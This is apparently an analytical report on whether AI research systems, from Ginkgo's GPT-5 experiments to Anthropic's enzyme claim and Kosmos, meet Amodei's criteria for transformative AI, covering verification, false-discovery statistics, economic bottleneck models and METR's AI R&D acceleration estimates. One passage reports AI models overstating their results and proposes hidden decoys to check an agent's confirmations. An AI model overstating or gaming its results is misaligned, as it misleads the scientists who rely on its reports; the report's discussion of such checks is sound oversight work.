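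GPT-5's work at Ginkgo comes closest to the criterion for sustained operation. It went through six rounds, used a general-purpose model and produced a result that specialists value. Its main shortcomings are that it was narrow and depended on staff. Amodei's virtual biologist should be able to move from proteins in a well to living cells, and to invent a new measurement when the existing one doesn't work, whereas GPT-5 adjusted ingredients within one fixed procedure. Researchers had also already used other forms of machine learning to look for better recipes.

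The Chalmers system comes closest to testing scientific hypotheses with its own equipment. It chose specific questions, included controls and based a new experiment on one of its results. Its research was also narrow, because every hypothesis concerned a substance added to yeast under stress, and it hasn't been shown to run for several days. Robin's research was broader than either laboratory's, but without people to do the lab work it would have produced only proposals.

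Amodei lets a person choose the task, so the answers in the first column don't disqualify these systems. The answers in the column on interventions are a more serious problem. To support a claim of independent laboratory work over several days, the developers would need to publish a log with the time of every loading, repair and transfer. Zhu and Cai judge self-driving laboratories in general similarly. They think these laboratories have shown that bounded experiments are feasible, but not that the equipment is reliable when left unattended in more open conditions.

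Together, the systems have covered most of a biologist's routine work. King thinks machines can already automate the individual components of science and that the central problem is integrating them. The cases support this, though a component may work in one laboratory because its staff have made the surrounding conditions easy. For example, connecting Robin to Ginkgo's robots wouldn't by itself give Robin a reliable way to grow human retinal cells.

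### What the builders expect

King and the Chalmers researcher Ievgeniia Tiukova expect autonomous systems to augment scientists for now, Wik reports. They expect the systems to take over more of the routine cycles of forming and testing hypotheses, while people set priorities, judge the wider significance of results and provide ethical oversight. King considers progress "ahead of schedule" on the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to develop AI capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050.

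Smith and colleagues, of Ginkgo and OpenAI, go further and predict that autonomous experiments will increasingly replace traditional laboratory work within a few years, which would free scientists for harder problems. Buntz (2026) points out in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that *Nature* covered their preprint under a headline about whether robot laboratories would replace biologists. The prediction is narrower than that headline because it concerns only bench work, and it seems reasonable for experiments that fit into standard plates.

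Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, argues for autonomous labs partly on the basis of cost. In *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he says that automation can turn a research budget that is 95% overhead into one that is 90% reagents, and produce ten times as much data per dollar. The podcast's summary also states that AI models can already outperform people at designing experiments, but it attributes the Ginkgo result to running experiments around the clock and sharing data across a hundred parallel hypotheses rather than to superior intelligence.

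Jewett has raised the same issue. According to a Chinese report on the dispute by 张, robots ran about 30,000 experiments for GPT-5, while students in Jewett's laboratory did 1,231 by hand. A scientist or an ordinary optimisation program using Ginkgo's robots might have done as well as GPT-5, or better, but the study didn't compare GPT-5 with either.

Ginkgo planned a contest to test whether OpenAI's agents design better experiments than people who have the same robots. The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest* describes Kelly's original idea of matching a top scientist against OpenAI's latest models. Jewett was to compete alone, but Ginkgo called off the duel shortly before it was due to start on 14 September 2026 and opened the event to any scientist. Both sides were to submit recipes for three proteins without seeing each other's, and Ginkgo's robots would test them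 all. The later proteins would also have to fold correctly, which is harder than producing a large amount. Ginkgo scheduled the rounds from mid-October to the end of the year, so there was no final result in early December.

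## Checking that a discovery is real, new and the system's own

Suppose a laboratory announces that its AI system has found a drug that slows the growth of a line of cancer cells. A bad batch of nutrient, rather than the drug, may have slowed the cells. Another group may already have reported the same effect. Or one of the laboratory's scientists may have suggested the drug to the system. Anyone judging the claim needs different evidence to rule out each possibility.

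### The checks in order

1. Repeat the experiment in other hands. Another laboratory should follow the written protocol with its own materials and equipment. Extra wells on the same plate are not enough, because they share one stock solution and one robot.
2. Test the controls. The judge asks what else could have produced the result and whether a control would have exposed it. If the system made its discovery by searching data, someone can scramble the data (by swapping the labels of sick and healthy patients at random, for instance) and run the search again. A system that still reports discoveries is finding patterns in noise.
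3. Search for earlier work. This means papers, preprints, patents and databases, but also a few telephone calls, since specialists know a good deal that they haven't published.
4. Find out what the system had already seen. The answer could have been in the model's training data, its saved notes, the papers it read during the run or the prompt.
5. Reconstruct from the logs how much people steered it. The logs must include abandoned runs and rejected proposals. If people picked the winner from fifty proposals, they did part of the work.

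Complete logs also help readers judge whether a result is real, because they include the failed tests. At the usual false-positive rate of 5%, a system that tests a useless drug five times has a 23% chance of getting at least one positive result.

This order avoids arguments about who deserves credit for a finding that turns out to be wrong. But a literature search may take an afternoon, while repeating the work may take several weeks, so a judge in a hurry might reasonably start with the search. The agent's final report can't settle any of the five. Zhu and Cai call autonomy verifiable only when someone can check the outcome with evidence beyond the model's account.

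### A-Lab's new materials

A-Lab, the robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, was the subject of a long dispute about the first four checks. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature*, reported that A-Lab had tried to make 58 inorganic compounds and succeeded with 41, or 71%. According to Chemistry World, the team reported 17 days of independent operation, at 21 experiments a day.

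A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and software compares this pattern with the one expected for the target compound. The comparison can mislead because different crystals sometimes produce almost the same peaks. In 2024, chemists including Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and Robert Palgrave of University College London reviewed the results and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

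One of the critics' objections was that many of A-Lab's products were known materials with disordered crystals, in which two metals share the same positions at random. Real materials often have this disorder, but the calculations used to choose A-Lab's targets gave each element its own positions.

In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the platform that predicted the materials, not necessarily new to science, and removed the word from the paper's title. They also re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, which confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left the other four inconclusive. They dropped a further compound, an oxide of zinc, chromium and iron, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data.

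Removing that oxide from the list of targets as well would lower the success rate to 36 out of 57, or 63%. Peer reviewers examined the new analysis, so the identifications no longer depend on A-Lab's software alone. But reanalyzing the same patterns provides weaker evidence than having a second laboratory make the same powders, and it doesn't help much where two structures produce the same peaks. The critics prevailed on novelty, since the A-Lab team no longer claims that the materials were new to science.

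The result is still useful for judging whether robots can make a long list of compounds with little help, but it is poor evidence that they can discover materials. The experiments took 17 days, and the correction came more than two years after the paper.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a biology research group with its own laboratory and reported the group's first result. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched DNA data for 21 hours. They noticed an array of repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria, near the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as an odd set of repeats. Anthropic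 named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

Anyone with the sequences can confirm that the pattern exists by looking for the repeats. Its importance is much less certain. Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active and doesn't know what the system does for the virus, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which compares the announcement with the company's technical report. In a widely shared post described in *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Feng Zhang of MIT, who reviewed Anthropic's preprint, was more encouraging and thought the finding deserved further investigation.

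Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had published none of this. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about such systems. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of ART, but acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself.

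These statements are compatible because ART can be new to the literature but familiar to specialists. A search of published papers would not show that specialists already knew of it. If Mestre's team saw the same repeats independently, his objection strengthens the finding in one respect, because a second group has already confirmed that the pattern is real.

#### What Claude had seen

In judging Claude's abilities, whether it learned about the repeats from Mestre matters much more than who found them first. The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude and had used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. The company answered that it had not trained Claude on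 any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

The match between the findings is weak evidence of a leak, because the repeats are in the viruses' DNA and two careful groups ought to find the same ones. But Anthropic's denial concerns conversations with users, and unpublished work can reach a training set in other ways, such as through a conference abstract or code left on a public website.

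An independent examiner with access to the training data could improve on both arguments by searching the data for the Copenhagen team's sequences and for "jumbotrons", the team's nickname for the enzymes. Anthropic could also repeat the search that led to the discovery, using a model trained before the team began sharing its work, although an older model might fail simply because it is less capable.

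#### What people did

*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic's own accounts differ on how much people contributed. The announcement limits the scientists' involvement to the initial prompt and the laboratory work, while Amodei wrote that Claude had "mostly, though not entirely" found the system.

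The technical report, as Bot Mutiny describes it, explains part of the difference. The agents searched without human intervention, then delivered written reports to human reviewers. In the next phase, Anthropic's scientists directed the analysis, and Claude wrote and ran the code. Claude therefore has a good claim to the search but a weaker one to the analysis. To decide how much weaker, a judge would need the full prompt, the number of reports the reviewers received, and their reasons for picking this one.

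Even on Anthropic's account, the search is only modest evidence of multi-day autonomy and independent laboratory work. It lasted 21.5 hours. The agents used 215.6 million tokens in 949 sessions, or about 227,000 per session, which looks more like many parallel investigations than a single long one. Human scientists did all the laboratory work.

### Kosmos and its interpretations

Finding a result that other scientists already know can test a system's ability better than finding a new one, because the result can be checked against theirs. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a data-analysis system of the same name from Edison Scientific, which grew out of FutureHouse. A person gives the system a dataset and an open-ended goal, and it works for up to 12 hours, repeatedly analysing data, reading papers and forming hypotheses. In an average run, it executes about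 42,000 lines of code and reads about 1,500 papers.

Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries by Kosmos, four of which they consider new contributions. The other three match findings in preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos did not access during its runs. Before counting these three as independent work, a judge should also check whether the findings were in the training data of the language models inside Kosmos.

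Kosmos links each statement in its reports to the code or paper behind it, so a reader can check each one. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three reports.

| Type of statement | Number checked | Judged accurate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines evidence | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

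Kosmos did worst on interpretations, which are usually what people mean by a discovery. An analysis may correctly find that a gene is less active in older brain cells, but the interesting claim is that this makes the cells vulnerable to disease. The sample had only 19 interpretations, so the true accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. If a conclusion depends on one statement of each type, and the errors are independent, all three will be right about 41% of the time. The overall accuracy of 79.4% is therefore a poor guide to whether a report's main conclusion is correct.

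Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that a single run did the equivalent of about six months of their own research. On that estimate, 12 hours of computing can leave them with six months' worth of claims to check, of which about a fifth are wrong.

### A thousand hypotheses

Chance produces some false discoveries even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a system tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Its experiments detect a real effect 80% of the time (their power) and seem to detect an effect that isn't there 5% of the time (their false-positive rate).

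The system detects 80 of the 100 true effects. It also gets positive results for 45 of the 900 false hypotheses. Of these 125 positive results, 36% are false.

The laboratory now repeats each of the 125 experiments once, independently. This time, 64 of the 80 true effects and about two of the 45 false ones pass, so the share of false results among those that pass drops to 3.4%. The laboratory has removed 95% of its false discoveries by doing one-eighth more experiments.

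It has also lost 16 true effects that failed the repeat by chance. These are about 27% of all failures, so one failed repeat is a reason to doubt a finding but does not disprove it.

The result depends heavily on how many of the hypotheses were true to begin with. If π is that share, *w* the power and α the false-positive rate, the false share of the positive results is

α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + *w*π].

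For findings that also pass one independent repeat, α² replaces α and *w*² replaces *w*. The table shows results for 1,000 hypotheses with the same power and false-positive rate as before.

| Hypotheses that are true | Positive results | False share | False share after one repeat |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 275 | 13% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 125 | 36% | 3.4% |
| 1% | About 58 | 86% | 28% |

A robot laboratory that runs around the clock has the same error rates as a student doing the same experiments, but it makes far more errors because it runs more of them. If 10% of the hypotheses tested are true, a student who tests 20 a year gets about one false positive and has months to become suspicious of it. A robot laboratory that tests 20 a week gets about 47 a year. Cheap experiments also reduce the need to be selective. If the laboratory starts testing less likely hypotheses, it moves towards the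 bottom row of the table, where more than a quarter of the findings are still false after a single repeat.

In a closed loop, a false finding can also send later experiments in the wrong direction. If a line of research depends on three unrepeated positive results, the chance that all three are true is 0.64³, or 26%. One successful repeat of each raises the chance to 90%. Later experiments may expose an early mistake, but only if the system designs them so that they could contradict it.

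King warns that AI scientists could "automate error" and argues that they need complete provenance, a record of where each result came from. A laboratory with such a record can trace and withdraw everything that depended on a result that turns out to be false.

### Whether the system can do the repeating

The system can do much of this work. Robots can repeat the same protocol as often as needed, and re-analysing data is already quick. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw chemical measurements and a two-sentence prompt. The model finished its two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the compound's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

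However, this calculation assumes that the repeats are independent. Suppose that 15 of the 45 false positives come from a lasting fault, such as a contaminated stock or an instrument that misreads one corner of the plate. If the same laboratory repeats the experiments without changing anything, all 15 will pass again. So will one or two of the other 30, and about 20% of the confirmed findings will be false instead of 3.4%. Repeating the experiments in a laboratory without the fault would bring the figure back to about 3%. The original laboratory could remove some of these faults by using fresh stock, a different instrument and new positions on the plate, but only the faults that somebody had anticipated.

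The agent's judgment is another problem, since the models in Epoch AI's research test overstated their results. King points out that science suits AI partly because nature doesn't try to deceive anyone, but we can't assume the same of a model that has learned to produce whatever earns a good score. Someone other than the agent should therefore decide which results to repeat, and set the measurement and the pass mark beforehand.

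The person in charge can also add decoys. Suppose they mix 20 compounds with no effect in with the positive ones, under code numbers the agent can't look up. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the system should confirm about one of them. It would confirm four or more by chance less than 2% of the time, so that result would mean its confirmations of the real candidates are unreliable too.

The findings that matter most should still go to another laboratory. Anthropic had two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, make and test some proteins that Claude had designed to attach to chosen targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. A negative result from the second laboratory may be hard to interpret, because the laboratory may lack a skill that the protocol leaves out. Sending it some of the original materials and a sample known to work helps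 to distinguish a false finding from a true one that the laboratory failed to reproduce.

But outside tests are slow. The Next Web notes that physical validation of proteins still takes weeks, and Anthropic observes that most of the recent AI discoveries have come in fields where verification is relatively fast. If an outside laboratory needs three weeks to test ten findings, all 125 will take about nine months. The robots should therefore try to reproduce all the findings first, so that the outside laboratory only has to test those they can reproduce.

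## Whether meeting both criteria makes a system transformative

A laboratory that needs nine months to confirm its AI system's findings has not become ten times faster, however quickly the system produced them. A system could therefore meet both of Amodei's criteria while biology progressed at close to its present speed.

A system could also meet both criteria with ordinary skill. Suppose there is only one copy of a system, and it runs week-long cell experiments as well as an average graduate student does, for the cost of a student's salary. Biology would gain only the equivalent of one more graduate student. Amodei's argument for a transformation relies just as much on the other properties in his definition, above all the Nobel-level ability and the millions of copies. The two criteria are therefore not sufficient by themselves. It is harder to say whether all six properties together would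 be.

### Amodei's case for tenfold progress

Amodei estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. Many are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, and a technique for making nerve cells fire by shining light on them. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

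His evidence is the history of discoveries. A small number of scientists make them, often repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many began as cheap side projects. Some came long after they became possible. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general.

Each of these patterns has other explanations. A scientist who makes one famous discovery attracts money and good students, which makes a second more likely. We seldom hear about the cheap side projects that failed. Part of the CRISPR delay was also spent waiting for data, because biologists worked out what the system does by matching its sequences to those of viruses, and somebody had to sequence the viruses first. More intelligence would probably have shortened the delay, but nobody knows by how much.

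Amodei himself lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
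- **Human constraints.** Laws, clinical trials and habits all take time to satisfy or change.
- **Physical law.** A chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

He considers the first three the main obstacles in biology, with human constraints becoming important once a drug reaches clinical trials. So he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. This makes sense if each line of research has a minimum duration but any number can run at once.

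### How much faster one project can go

A 12-week project might consist of four weeks of thinking (reading, planning and analysis) and eight weeks of experiments. If an AI system did all the thinking instantly, the project would take eight weeks, which is 1.5 times as fast. If the system thought only ten times as fast as a person, the project would take 8.4 weeks, which is 1.43 times as fast. Nearly all the benefit comes from that first tenfold improvement, so thinking a thousand times as fast would add very little.

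If the system also chooses its experiments so well that it needs only half as many, the project takes four weeks and goes three times as fast. To go ten times as fast, it would have to finish the experiments in 1.2 weeks, a reduction of 85%.

Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

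times as fast. With *f* at one-third, the result can never exceed 1.5. In the yeast study described earlier, where growth took up most of each round, the limit was lower still.

### Weak links in research and in the economy

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) studies this problem on a larger scale, asking how much progress a research budget buys as machines improve. His model divides research into tasks, some done by people and others by machines, including microscopes as well as AI. Progress depends on an average of output across all tasks, in which the tasks with the lowest output count most.

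His main examples use the harmonic mean. Suppose two tasks matter equally and each has an output of 1. If the output of one becomes infinite, the ordinary average also becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

Benjamin Jones defines AI as transformative for a field if it speeds up progress there tenfold. He assumes that about a third of research spending goes on machines and other things besides labour. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those tasks, and equipment such as centrifuges and particle accelerators still did the rest, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

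The 2.25 is higher than the 1.5 in the 12-week project, even though machines account for a third of the spending in the first case and thinking accounts for a third of the time in the second. It is higher because a laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. But spending more doesn't make cells grow faster, so 1.5 is the better guide to how soon a single project will finish.

Taking over tasks from people has a much larger effect. If machines are infinitely good at what they do and people keep a share *ρ* of their present tasks, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(2*ρ*/3)².

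| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Speed of progress |
|---:|---:|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

AI therefore has to take over slightly more than half of people's tasks before progress can be ten times as fast, however intelligent the AI is. The productivity it needs then falls as its share of tasks grows, from about a hundred times that of today's machines at 60% to about ten times at 80%. Benjamin Jones concludes that if computers can't do more than half of the research tasks in a field, Amodei's powerful AI will not be transformative there.

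The laboratory criterion matters a great deal on this account, because a system that runs experiments takes over tasks that a system confined to a computer has to leave to people. But the criterion requires only that the system can control equipment, regardless of how much of the laboratory's work this covers. At Ginkgo, for example, people still did much of the work around the robots. Anyone predicting a system's effect on biology should list the tasks that remain for people.

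The results depend heavily on using the harmonic mean. To justify this choice, Benjamin Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the harmonic mean roughly fitted the median field. But that study compared teams of people rather than people working with machines. He also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. This is good evidence about machines that do one task, but weaker evidence about a system that could do nearly all tasks, since no such system has existed.

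Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) presents a similar model of the whole economy. Machines gradually take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas, and the tasks left to people are "weak links" that limit total output. After fitting the model to American data, Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even with machines improving at their actual rate.

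If AI continues this pattern, the model predicts economic growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones explains that the vast majority of weak links must be removed before growth accelerates. One example he gives of work people still do is choosing which hypothesis to test.

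*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take these bottlenecks. A reply to Charles Jones, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in his fastest scenario, because it forecasts earlier automation. Only the higher figure is close to the 32% in Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

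Much of this dispute is about whether AI will take over the last tasks in ten years or in fifty. Both sides can accept that one unautomated task may hold up the rest. The two criteria don't settle the question of timing, since a system could run a biology laboratory superbly while every farm, hospital and building site still needed people.

### What scientists report so far

AI has already sped up the thinking in many laboratories, which provides some evidence of the effects. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. If work that used to fill a 40-hour week now takes 33 hours, they are working about 1.2 times as fast.

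About 41% of the scientists reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% reported that it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and checking. The scientists also spent substantial time verifying AI output and reported a shift towards safer questions.

Other sources are consistent with this. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less with lab work than with other research. For *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Of the scientists they surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this is a forecast by people who had chosen to enrol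 in a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

AI systems that propose research can make the imbalance worse. According to Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Robin and Google's Co-Scientist took hours to do reading, hypothesis refinement and interpretation that would usually take a team weeks or months, but the experiments took just as long. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

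These findings may not apply to a virtual biologist, because they describe tools that mostly leave the experiments to people. A longer backlog can also be useful. A laboratory that once tested 20 of its 25 ideas may do better by testing the best 20 out of 100, if it can tell which those are. Current agents are weak at this, as their failures in choosing the first experiment on LabBench showed.

Gains for individual scientists may also fail to add up to gains for science. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *Could AI slow science?* and warn against common-sense predictions about what a new technology will do to an old institution, such as the Catholic Church's expectation that the printing press would strengthen its position by producing Bibles. They have also argued that AI will take decades to change the economy, because organisations adopt new tools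 slowly and have to rearrange their work to benefit from them.

Amodei considers medicine a partial exception. Developing a drug is slow, but once regulators approve one, doctors generally use it. He blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months.

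This answers only part of the objection. A trial of a very effective drug can be small, but it still has to last long enough for side effects to appear, and a trial of an ageing treatment might take decades. Amodei hopes for reliable early signs of ageing that would allow shorter trials. Most research isn't medical, and farmers or factory owners may be content with what they have even when a better crop or industrial enzyme is available.

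### Ways around the slow experiments

Amodei's main reply to the bottleneck argument is that many experiments can run at once. If ten laboratories each work 1.5 times as fast, they produce 15 times as many findings a year as one laboratory did before. Running experiments in parallel helps when the discoveries don't depend on one another, which he thinks is true of many and perhaps most of the important ones, but not when a cure needs five discoveries in a fixed order.

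Parallel work is also more expensive than it first appears, because although copying a model is cheap, a million virtual biologists would need benches, robots, reagents and waste disposal. In the example, a factor of ten comes from building nine extra laboratories, which people could have done without AI, and only the remaining factor of 1.5 comes from faster thinking. AI would have to make the laboratories cheaper, or make the results valuable enough to justify their cost.

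Better experiments can shorten the sequence. Suppose a biologist has 256 possible explanations for a result, and each one-week experiment gives a yes-or-no answer that rules out half of the remaining ones. Finding the right explanation takes eight weeks. If each experiment instead had four clearly different outcomes, each leaving a quarter of the explanations, it would take four weeks. This is one way to achieve the halving in the 12-week project. But real measurements are often too noisy to separate four outcomes, and repeating them to be sure would use up some of the time saved.

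New methods could save far more time. A three-week cell test that predicted a drug's effects as well as a six-month animal study would make that stage more than eight times as fast. Amodei expects AI to invent such substitutes and better instruments for collecting data. But scientists would first have to show that the new test agrees with the old one, and they can't finish that comparison until the slow experiments are done.

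For this reason, Amodei expects the other limits to constrain intelligence heavily at first and less over time. Someone who measured a system's effect on biology after one year might find very little, but that would be weak evidence about its effect in the tenth year.

We think these replies make large gains in biology plausible for a system with all six properties. But the two criteria are still not a sufficient test, because each reply depends on something the criteria leave out: money and space for parallel work, judgment in designing experiments, or the inventiveness to replace a method.

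### Transformation without a laboratory

The criteria could still be necessary, meaning that no system would be transformative without meeting both. Mathematics is the obvious test, since it needs no laboratory and AI has recently solved some of its most famous problems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, which had been open for more than 160 years when AI helped to prove it in November 2026.

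The 3-SAT problem asks whether a list of yes-or-no conditions, each involving three variables, can all hold at once. Computer scientists widely assumed that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by finding methods whose time grows more slowly than any exponential. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

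Checking was also quick. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a computer-checkable version was ready the next day. By contrast, an outside laboratory might need three weeks to test ten biological findings. Benjamin Jones's model predicts this difference. He expects superintelligence to multiply progress enormously in fields such as pure mathematics, where thinking is nearly all of the work, but perhaps only modestly in drug development.

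Whether meeting both criteria makes a system transformative depends on what has to change. Benjamin Jones's definition allows AI to be transformative for one field at a time, and mathematics may already qualify. Checking this would require comparing the rate of important mathematical results before and after the use of AI. METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for such a change in public records of discoveries in mathematics, cybersecurity and algorithms, but they published in August 2026, before the results described here.

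Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and a proof doesn't do that by itself. The 3-SAT result undermines many theorems that assumed the old hypothesis. But it concerns how running time grows for very large problems, so it need not make any program faster on problems of the size engineers deal with. For now, we would say the result has transformed mathematics but has not changed the world on the scale Karnofsky requires.

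The mathematical results are still a reason not to make the laboratory criterion a requirement. They show that an AI system can do work of the highest scientific quality without using laboratory instruments, and some work of this kind might have large effects outside its own field. AI research is the most likely example, because its experiments run on computers. A system could start a transformation without doing any laboratory work itself, by speeding up AI research until its successors could design robots and laboratories. Cotra's virtual remote worker and Karnofsky's autonomous weapons are other routes that don't depend on biology.

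Multi-day autonomy may not be necessary either. Suppose an agent needs half an hour of a person's attention for every eight hours it works. One person could then supervise 16 agents, and if each did as much work as a human colleague, output per person would rise sixteenfold, even though no agent had worked unattended for a day. Longer unattended intervals would let one person supervise more agents, but agents could transform the economy before any of them met Amodei's criterion.

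That calculation ignores other demands on people's time. If they also have to choose the projects, meet clients or approve the results, they run out of time long before they reach 16 agents. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a researcher worked, and many of the agents' tasks failed. Autonomy is valuable because people's time is limited, but the time a person spends on each result matters more than whether a run lasts three days.

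### Adequacy as a rival criterion

Cotra's newer milestones directly measure dependence on people. A tool can be extremely helpful and still fall short of adequacy, the point at which work in a field would continue, even if badly, with no people doing any of it.

For laboratories, adequacy is stricter than Amodei's criteria in one respect. A virtual biologist that directs technicians could meet those criteria, but its output would fall to zero if the technicians left. A robot laboratory's output would also fall to zero if nobody restocked it. Adequacy is more lenient in another respect, because it sets no standard for the quality or speed of the work, so a laboratory that produced one minor result a year on its own would be adequate.

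Adequacy is therefore no better as a test of transformation. Tractors transformed farming without being adequate at it, and a barely adequate system would change nothing while competent people were available. Adequacy is more useful for deciding whether people could lose control of a field, or whether the field would survive their absence. Parity, the point where losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people, is a better measure of how much the AI contributes. But a field could reach parity while progressing no faster than before if its people had stopped doing the work.

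### Measured acceleration of AI research

Another approach is to measure how much faster a field is moving. METR did this for AI research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

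The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of doubling it.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

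Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI's automation of the work, not just more computing. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

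On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and a judge shouldn't treat it as a second measurement confirming METR's.

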